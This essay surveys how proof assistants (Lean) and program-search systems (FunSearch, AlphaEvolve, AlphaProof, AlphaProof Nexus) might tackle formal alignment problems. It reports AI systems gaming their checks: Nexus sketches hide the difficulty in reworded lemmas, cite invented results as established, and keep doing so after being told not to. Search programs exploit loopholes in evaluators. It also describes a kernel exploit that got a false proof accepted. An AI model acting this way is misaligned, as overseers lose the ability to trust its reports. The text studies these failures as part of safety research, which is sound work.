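# Theorem provers and program search applied to formal alignment problems

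## What it means to give an alignment problem to a prover or a search program

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so even when they become capable enough to resist correction. Some of the work is engineering, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, while some is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as working out what goals would make a machine indifferent to being switched off.

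Researchers would like AI to help with this work, but a system that gives advice on alignment might itself be misaligned, and a person who can't judge the advice has no way to tell. One proposal is to use a system that produces only objects a simple program can check, such as a mathematical proof or a short piece of code with a measurable result. People can then use an object without trusting the system that found it, however large and opaque that system is. They still have to trust the checking program and be sure that it checked the right thing.

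Google DeepMind has built several systems that search for answers a computer can check. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs that score well on a test, while AlphaProof searches for formal proofs. These systems work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, a computer may take a long time to find the factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them by multiplying.

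A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer by fixed rules. An evaluator is a program that gives the answer a numerical score, which a search then tries to raise. Both are useful only once someone has stated the problem precisely. If the problem concerns a system's behaviour, that statement is a specification of what the system must do or must never do.

### How a proof assistant works

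Proof assistants have the strictest checkers in wide use. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in them as code, and the software checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant that AI developers use most. According to The Indian Express, Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and people use it to formalise mathematics and verify software. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly because of the size of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

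Here is a complete theorem in Lean, together with the definition it needs:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is a natural number k with n = 2k. The next two lines state the theorem that if a and b are both even, so is a + b. Everything after the first `by` is the proof. It takes from the hypotheses numbers j and k with a = 2j and b = 2k, then uses j + k as the number whose double is a + b. `omega`, a routine that settles simple equations and inequalities about whole numbers, does the remaining arithmetic.

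Lean turns these instructions into a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument, and passes the term to its kernel. The kernel is a comparatively small program that implements Lean's logic and little else. It relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, under which a mathematical proposition is a type (the kind of label that tells a programming language whether a value is, say, a number or a list) and a proof is a program of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks that the program has the right type. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty term, the kernel would therefore reject it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), calls this division between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. The kernel checks a term in the same way whether a person, a routine or a neural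 network wrote it.

Somebody who has stated a theorem in Lean but not proved it can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean will process the file and issue a warning. Lean's reference manual explains that `sorry` uses a special axiom that can prove anything, so a finished proof must not use it. But a statement that ends in `sorry` is a convenient way to pose a problem to a machine, which must replace the `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts. The *Formal Conjectures* entry in Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, describes a Google DeepMind collection of open problems in this form.

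### What acceptance does and does not guarantee

If the kernel accepts the proof above, the theorem follows from the definition and Lean's axioms for every pair of natural numbers, which no amount of testing could show. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone deleted "2 *" from the definition, every number would count as even, because a number would only have to equal some number. The same proof would still compile and the theorem would keep its name, but it would be trivial.

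According to Lean's manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A formal statement that fails to express the informal claim behind it is a misformalization, and such errors can be small. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

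That mistake would be noticed quickly, because it makes the statement false and no proof of it will compile. The altered definition of "even" is more worrying, because it makes the statement too easy and the prover succeeds. Anyone who gives a badly worded problem to a strong prover should expect to discover mistakes that make the statement false, but not mistakes that make it too easy.

Lean's documentation separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit the software, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The ordinary tick mark beside a theorem doesn't reveal a `sorry` in an earlier result that the theorem depends on, but a command that lists every axiom in use does. The recommended tool for malicious attempts is `comparator`. According to Reservoir, a person writes a file containing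 the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and an untrusted party supplies a second file with the solution. According to Lean's manual, the tool then builds the solution in a sandbox (an isolated environment), exports the bare proof, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the person asked for.

In July 2026, according to Lean's release notes (2026), Ramana Kumar found a bug that let malicious code get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", and hence of any theorem, even when the user ran `comparator`. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against an adversary patient enough to find a bug in each.

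Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how Lean's developers responded. A public test site now has 36 checkers, and he wrote one, `con-leche`, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. He also writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. That is mildly reassuring, but the verified checker is the better safeguard because the proposal is meant to work for systems whose intentions nobody knows.

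All of this machinery came into use at once in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found it with the help of the company's model Claude, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and by his own account a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

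- The statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof, among them `con-leche` and another with a correctness proof of its own, relative to set theory.

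This is a very strong demonstration of the proposal. People accepted a very important result from a process they could not follow. They were right to do so because the part they had to read was short and they had read it long before.

Other statements are much longer. Xena's post mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib because the library lacks some of the definitions it needs. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. OpenAI released 290 AI-generated papers with accompanying Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does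 not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A theorem about an AI system would probably resemble these cases more than the Riemann Hypothesis, because whoever wrote it would have to supply most of the definitions.

An accepted proof also does not show that an accompanying explanation in ordinary language is accurate. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues this for autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. An AI system told to produce something that compiles may change the argument in translation, and the paper argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds, but it matters a good deal to a safety team that plans to act on the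 written explanation.

### Yes-or-no targets, graded targets, and targets nobody has stated

Alignment problems differ in how much of this apparatus they can use. The most favourable case is a yes-or-no target, where a checker can accept or reject a proposed proof. An example is the claim that the software confining an AI agent never lets the agent write to a file outside its own folder. A proof of that claim for a given version of the software settles the question for that version. A prover's failure to find a proof does not show that the claim is false, which would take a proof of the opposite or a counterexample.

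A graded target gives the search a score to raise instead of a statement to prove. For example, a team might look for the monitoring program that catches the largest share of sabotage attempts in a fixed set of recorded agent runs, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Search programs suit this kind of work because a near miss scores better than a bad miss, which lets them improve candidates gradually. A program's score on the recorded runs does not show that it will do as well on new ones or that no better program exists.

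Other targets have no agreed formal statement, such as whether a model is honest with its users. Researchers can easily write a formula or a test for honesty, but they would disagree about whether it captures what they meant, and a checker cannot settle that disagreement. A target can leave this category if someone proposes a definition that others come to accept, and much theoretical work on alignment consists of attempts to find such definitions.

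*Formal Conjectures* contains the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The Lean statement leaves a blank for the number. The logic allows a solver to fill the blank with a restatement of the question, which makes the proof trivial, and the kernel will accept it. According to Reservoir's page, an answer with a valid proof is therefore not necessarily a solution. Questions of the form "under what conditions will an agent accept correction?" have the same weakness. The checker can confirm that the stated conditions are right, but a person has to decide whether they are informative.

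### Where alignment might supply such targets

Three areas look like plausible sources of problems for a prover or a search program.

Software verification is the most developed case. It works with verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth implies that a program meets part of its specification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and had two AI provers supply the proofs the specification required. They conclude that AI output cannot compromise soundness, since the Lean kernel checks every proof. That seems right for the proofs, but someone still has to check that the translation from Rust and the specification are correct. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that want to verify the world's software this way, similarly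 observes that people must write the specification before the AI can start, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once an application is in use.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, pursued as groundwork for alignment. A conjecture in this field is an unproved mathematical claim about idealised agents. Once it is stated in Lean, a prover can try to prove or disprove it like any other formal claim, though formalising it may be most of the research.

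The remaining area is the study of neural networks' internal workings. A circuit hypothesis is a claim that a specific part of a network carries out a specific computation and accounts for a given behaviour. Researchers can score such a claim by experiment or, if the network is small enough, try to prove a version of it.

The proposal raises two questions in each area. Which alignment problems can people write in a form that a checker or an evaluator can handle? And how much would solving the written form help with the original problem? A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. The claim about an agent's folder is fairly easy to write formally, but a proof of it would remove only one of many routes to harm. A proof that a model is honest would be far more useful, but nobody yet knows how to state that claim formally.

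## How FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof work

Each system pairs a neural network that makes guesses with a much simpler program that tests them. The rest of the design depends on what the test returns. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the test gives each guess a graded score, so the search can build on the best ones. AlphaProof's test is yes-or-no, so a nearly finished proof gets no credit. AlphaProof Nexus, the newest of the family, also has a yes-or-no target but adds its own grading scheme.

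### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and tested it on several problems. The easiest to follow is the cap set problem, which asks for the largest cap set in n dimensions. A cap set is a collection of vectors of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position. Vectors are added digit by digit, discarding multiples of 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6, and for n = 8 the researchers put the number of possibilities at around 3^1,600, too many to try one by one.

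The user writes an evaluator and, usually, a skeleton program with one function left open. A simplified version for cap sets looks like this:

```python
def priority(v):          # the only part FunSearch rewrites
    return 0.0

def solve(n):
    chosen = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not completes_a_triple(v, chosen):
            chosen.append(v)
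    return chosen

def evaluate(n):
    return len(solve(n))
```

`solve` goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. A poor priority function therefore produces a small cap set, but the set is still valid. The starting function above gives every vector the same priority, so `solve` takes them in dictionary order. In two dimensions it keeps 00 and 01, rejects 02 (because 00 + 01 + 02 = 00), and ends with 00, 01, 10 and 11. In eight dimensions it keeps the 256 vectors that contain no 2, so the starting program scores 256.

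FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of `priority` from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It pastes them into a prompt in ascending order of score, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the first line of an empty function called `priority_v2`.
3. A language model writes the missing function. The model was Codey, a Google coding model, and the researchers gave it no extra training on these problems.
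4. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid, and stores the rest with their scores.

The prompt contains a worse version of a program followed by a better one, and the model writes the next version. Most attempts are no better, but this does little harm because the evaluator filters them out.

A search like this can get stuck when every stored program is a variation on the same mediocre idea. FunSearch guards against that by keeping several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the programs on the worse-scoring half of the islands and restarts each of those islands from the best program on a surviving one. Within an island, it groups programs by their scores and chooses group i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the group's score. The smaller T is, the more strongly the choice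 favours high scores.

After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known and twice the size of the one the starting program produced. Only 4 of 140 runs found one this large, but one success was enough because the result is easy to check. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer only has to check, for each of the roughly 131,000 pairs, that the third vector is not in the set.

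FunSearch outputs a short program that people can read and learn from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used it to study how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases, a rate measured by a number called the capacity. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the winning program treated certain groups of digits symmetrically, restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry, and reached 2.2202. More than four fifths of the total improvement came after a person had read the code. The best upper bound is 2.756, so a large gap remains.

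FunSearch also produced practical rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The researchers evolved a rule on small instances and tested it on larger ones. On the largest set in a standard benchmark, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the usual "best fit" rule. The rule did well on cases the search had never scored, which is encouraging for graded targets in general. However, the new cases were much like the old ones, and nobody was trying to make the rule fail.

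### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in 2025. It runs the same loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs, but with far looser limits. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One Python function of 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
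| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| What it optimises | One metric | Several metrics together |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Better results |

Being able to use several metrics would matter for safety work, where a single metric rarely measures everything people want. For example, a team designing a monitor for AI agents could score detected sabotage and false alarms separately.

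Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, while testing one candidate graph or set of points often takes a tiny fraction of a second. With the FunSearch approach, a system that calls the model once per candidate therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for the model. To avoid this, search mode evolves programs that are themselves search heuristics. The evaluator gives each program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it, then scores the program by the best construction it reaches. A single call to the language model can thus lead to millions of quick trials.

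Programs that make large, exploratory changes score well early in a run, but programs that fine-tune an almost optimal construction do better later. The final construction may come from a chain of a dozen different heuristics that would be tedious to read, but it is still an ordinary mathematical object that people can check without understanding the chain.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for one program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator can't test infinitely many sizes, so it averages the score over a range of them. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. The search took place in a finite version of three-dimensional space, where coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division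 by 4. The best earlier result had the same two main terms plus an unspecified error proportional to p.

A high average over many primes suggests that the formula holds for all primes but doesn't prove it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary language, which derived the formula and a proof. AlphaProof then converted the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction and Deep Think produced a proof, but the proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

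The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, and beating the published bound on one of the simpler problems cost only a few dollars in model calls. Advice from experts made a large difference. On a two-dimensional relative of the Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a set of a certain smaller size was possible. It then improved at once and eventually reached that size, although they had not told it how.

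AlphaEvolve can find constructions but can't prove that better ones don't exist. A small Kakeya set, for example, gives an upper bound on the minimum size but not a lower bound. Similarly, if someone used AlphaEvolve to look for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, finding one would prove that the system has a flaw, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that no such input exists.

A search for examples can still lead to a general theorem, as Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) show in *AI as a research partner*. They studied MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve every case. Researchers had already proved that it is also NP-hard to guarantee a solution within a factor of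 0.9883 of the best one. Nagda and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.987, which is a stronger result because it shows that even a weaker guarantee is NP-hard to achieve.

Proofs of this type use a gadget, a small network that translates pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. An existing theorem determines how strong a result a given gadget yields. AlphaEvolve therefore had to find only one gadget, and the theorem extended the improvement to networks of every size, a step the researchers call lifting. The gadget it found has 19 nodes, and some of its links carry 1,429 times the weight of others. Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find unusual networks of up to 163 nodes, which strengthened a second set of hardness results. Earlier computer searches had reached 10 nodes.

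Scoring a gadget took so much computation that AlphaEvolve was also used to improve the scoring program, making it 10,000 times faster. An AI system rewriting its own test would normally be a reason to distrust the result, so the researchers used the fast version only during the search and checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program. The same precaution would suit any safety evaluation whose full version is too slow to run thousands of times.

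A search program might help prove a general theorem about AI agents in the same way. But someone would first have to prove that some finite object is enough to establish the theorem, and in complexity theory that work took researchers many years.

### AlphaProof

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an incomplete proof. AlphaProof scores incomplete proofs with a network trained to estimate how far they are from completion.

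*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is the list of current hypotheses and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, one of Lean's proof commands, such as the `obtain` and `omega` in the theorem about even numbers. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and displays the new position. AlphaProof wins when no goals remain, and it loses one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

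Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. Suppose one part takes five more steps and another takes nine. AlphaProof values the position at −9, counting only the longer part, rather than −14, which would count both. This rule favors tactics that divide the difficulty evenly over those that leave one part nearly as hard as the original goal.

A network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and produces two outputs: a set of promising tactics, and an estimate of the number of steps left. A tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. At a position s it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

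Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(total visits to s's tactics) / (visits to a + 1)

Here Q(s,a) = γ^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of steps left after trying a, and γ is a constant below 1. Q is therefore close to 1 when few steps seem to remain. The network gives the tactic probability π(a|s), which the constant τ sharpens or flattens. The factor c(s) sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for tactics with high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

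When a goal has split into parts, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which directs it to the part that looks hardest. The proof needs every part, so if the hardest one turns out to be impossible, any time spent on the others is wasted.

AlphaProof's developers first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of positions and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. Most of its ability came from reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts problems and its successes become training data. This requires many different statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean. The developers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

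Many of the translations were wrong. This would ruin a result that somebody wanted to use, but it did little harm here because the problems were only for practice. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that is true or false, and AlphaProof spent part of its time trying to disprove statements, so it could learn from false ones too. The training system concentrated on problems that AlphaProof solved in some attempts and not others, and gave more search time to those it had failed.

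For very hard problems, AlphaProof does further reinforcement learning on the target problem and its variants. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these variants, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate lemmas. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry. With two minutes of search per problem on one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, it solved 33.2% of them. Increasing the search to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised this to 43.7%. Training on variants raised it to 58.3%, but took an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search.

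AlphaProof's first public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system.

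The conditions were quite different from those of the human contestants, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean experts translated the problems by hand. Four of the five problems outside geometry also asked for an answer, such as "find all functions that…", and Gemini supplied hundreds of candidates for these. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before it attempted a full proof of the rest. Hubert and colleagues report that each of its three solutions then took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. The main training had already used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and translating the practice problems had used another 100,000. Hubert and colleagues doubt that most academic groups could afford training on that scale.

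### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus is Google DeepMind's attempt to extend formal proof search from Olympiad problems, which have known solutions a few pages long, to open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes the system and gives its results.

The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comments in the file mark the parts the system may edit. Inside an editable block, the system can add definitions, lemmas and proof steps. It can also change individual values that the user has marked, such as the answer to a question. It must leave everything else unchanged, including the theorem statement.

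One of its successes was number 125 in a catalogue of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, which means roughly that they make up at least some fixed, nonzero share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. In the Lean file, the answer was an editable value and the proof was an editable block.

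A subagent, in this case a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro that can edit the file and read Lean's error messages, set the answer to "false". It then wrote a proof sketch, an outline in Lean with a `sorry` at each step still to prove, and sent the steps to AlphaProof, which proved all but one. The subagent judged the remaining step too large and broke it into three smaller lemmas. The first is that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together. AlphaProof proved all three, which completed the proof.

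For each request, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the sketch depends on something false. Nexus runs AlphaProof in its cheap mode, without training on variants, which uses about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem. At the same hourly price, the 500 TPU-days per problem used on the olympiad benchmark would cost about $26,000.

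Ten subagents work in parallel and share a database of sketches, an arrangement Tsoukalas and colleagues took from AlphaEvolve. The system needs a way to tell which sketches deserve more work, but Lean reports only whether a sketch compiles and whether any `sorry` remains. Counting the remaining gaps would be a poor guide, since a sketch's only gap may contain the entire difficulty. So the researchers had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank sketches seven at a time by how plausible, clear and original they looked. They converted the rankings into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which 400 extra points mean ten times the estimated strength.

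To choose the next sketch, Nexus takes the 64 with the highest ratings and picks the one with the highest value of

q + 0.2 · √(total visits) / (visits to this sketch + 1)

where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. This is almost the rule AlphaProof uses to choose tactics, with a language model's opinion in place of the estimated number of steps. The opinion may well be wrong, but a bad rating can only waste time, because Lean still has to accept the final proof. A separate tool also confirms that the proof is of the original statement and uses no forbidden axioms. For the proposal to use untrusted AI on alignment, this is probably the most useful feature of the design. An unreliable judge can steer the search quite freely so long as it has no say in what counts as a solution.

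Tsoukalas and colleagues ran Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026, with up to 3,000 working sessions per problem. It solved 9 of them, or 2.5%. After each success, experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original problem. In two cases the team had to correct an ambiguous word and run the system again. The nine statements come from seven numbered problems, and one is a variant that Erdős did not pose. Two others, both from a 1970 paper, had been open for 56 years, but a small change to a construction in that paper was later found to answer them too.

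Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the 344 failures. Anyone who can't tell in advance which problems are tractable will have to pay for the failures too. A simpler version of the system later solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the harder ones.

The success rate was higher on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences and their properties, with 44 successes out of 492. This may be partly because Gemini had picked these conjectures from 2,649 candidates, in part because they suited automated proof. Gemini also translated them into Lean. To catch errors, the researchers required Nexus to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture, and they checked the 44 results by hand.

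The team also gave Nexus an optimisation algorithm whose guaranteed speed was in question and let it change the schedule of step sizes. Nexus found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a better guarantee than anyone had proved before. Alignment researchers might want to build safety mechanisms this way, by searching for a design together with a proof that it works, but somebody would have to be able to state the guarantee.

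Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the problems the system had failed to solve. Often the sketch looked substantial but had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which was the target slightly reworded. This continued even when the system was told not to do it. For several other problems, the researchers found that the sketch relied on lemmas the system had invented and described as established results in the literature.

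These gaps are easy to find in Lean because each is marked with `sorry`, but a busy reader could easily miss a false appeal to a well-known theorem in an ordinary written argument. The raters were told to mark down sketches that left out the central idea, yet such sketches still ranked highest, perhaps because there was nothing better to choose from. A high rating from a language model was a poor sign that a proof was nearly done.

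### What the user has to supply

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need an evaluator, and its form affects how well the search works. For example, one of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs. This gave better and faster results because it rewarded moving cylinders closer together before any pair touched. They also had to watch for programs that exploited loopholes in an evaluator.

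AlphaProof and Nexus need a problem to be stated in Lean, and machine translation into Lean was unreliable. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct statement for 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems, and for only a third of those in combinatorics, even though olympiad problems are short and use standard vocabulary. The catalogue of Erdős problems has more than 1,200 entries, and Nexus could attempt only the 353 that people had already formalised.

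Tests also have to be fast. FunSearch could make a million attempts because scoring a cap set takes very little time. AlphaEvolve can use evaluations that take hours, but it still needs thousands of samples. Many measurements in alignment are slower or more expensive than that, such as training a new model for each candidate method or paying experts to read long transcripts. A team would then have to search using a faster, cheaper substitute and keep the real measurement for the few best candidates, much as Nagda and colleagues did with their gadgets. Their fast and slow tests measured the same thing, but a substitute for expert judgement might measure something else.

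Finally, the search has to be able to reach the answer. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve good at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a new insight. Nexus did best in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib already contains most of the necessary definitions and lemmas. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof as working within a fixed library of concepts, and consider adding new ones a particularly hard next step. Many problems in agent foundations still lack the necessary definitions, and a person would have to supply them before any of these systems had something to prove.

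## The case for using provers on alignment

People who want to use provers on alignment have one of two aims. Some hope that machines will prove theorems about idealised agents quickly enough for agent foundations to mature before very capable AI arrives. Others want a proof for each powerful AI system that it will stay within stated limits.

### A search for simple mathematical answers

In *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, Donald Hobson starts with a neural network trained only to produce formal proofs. A person gives it definitions, down to the axioms of set theory, but no proofs. The network learns by trying to prove or disprove random statements built from those definitions. The person then adds definitions of how computer programs behave, so that the network can try to answer questions like "Will program X do Y?"

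Researchers next choose a toy problem and search for short programs that solve it and that the network can prove many short theorems about. They hope to learn something from these programs about how AI can work. This search would tend to select trivial programs, since it is easy to prove things about a program that returns its input unchanged. To avoid this, Hobson would ignore theorems that also hold for trivial programs, theorems with proofs of only a few lines, and theorems that a version of the network one-tenth the size can prove.

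After AlphaProof's olympiad result, Hobson wrote that this kind of search would be worthwhile if many alignment problems have simple solutions. His examples of such problems are corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and value learning (getting an AI to work out what people want). By a simple solution he means something like expected utility maximisation (choosing the action with the best outcome on average), causal models, or logical induction (assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved). Theorems determine each of these almost uniquely. Each is short to state in the right vocabulary, and an expert could recognise its value in a few days, though inventing it is much harder.

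Hobson also suggests measuring a theorem's usefulness by adding it to a prover's assumptions and counting how often the prover uses it on randomly generated statements. Associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), should score well. But Hobson points out that "1 = 2" would also score extremely well, because anything follows from a contradiction. The measure therefore makes sense only for statements that a checker has already accepted.

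The argument comes to this:

1. Many alignment problems have solutions that are simple, nearly unique mathematical structures.
2. Such structures have many short, useful theorems, so a prover can help to find them.
3. Experts can recognise a good structure far more easily than they can invent one.
4. A system trained only on formal logic knows too little about people to manipulate them.

Conclusion: a search with such a system is a fairly safe way to look for solutions.

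The case depends almost entirely on premise 1, and the evidence for it is thin. Expected utility and logical induction are successes, but we can't tell from them how many other problems have no neat answer. Premise 1 is also hard to reconcile with premise 4 for value learning, where a solution may need facts about people that the system lacks by design. Corrigibility looks like a better candidate, since a theorem about it could cover agents and overseers of any kind.

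Random statements also have a practical drawback. AlphaProof practised on human-written problems of suitable difficulty, translated into formal statements. Random statements would probably be trivial or hopeless much more often, and a theorem that helps prove them might not help with anything people care about.

Hobson thinks that querying such a system should be safe, but he insists that running the programs it finds is not. He wants people to read them on a machine with no software that can run them. One of his examples of a dangerous program is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent, which is also simple in his sense and would not be friendly to people. The search can't separate safe designs from dangerous ones, so the people reading the programs would have to do it.

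### Speeding up one step of the research

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, drew a more modest conclusion from AlphaProof. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress in agent foundations might decide whether people succeed in aligning advanced AI.
2. The research is a loop in which people propose a formal definition, prove what follows from it, and revise it. Proof is a critical step in that loop.
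3. AI can speed up this step, and will do so more as it improves.
4. Theorems contribute little to capability research at present, so a better prover would help that research less.

Conclusion: a safety-conscious project to build proof assistants for agent foundations would reduce the risk from AI.

Suppose a researcher defines an agent as corrigible if it never interferes with its off switch. A prover might show within minutes that an agent that does nothing satisfies the definition. The researcher would then add a requirement that the agent be useful and try again. Without the prover, she might spend weeks building on the bad definition before noticing the problem.

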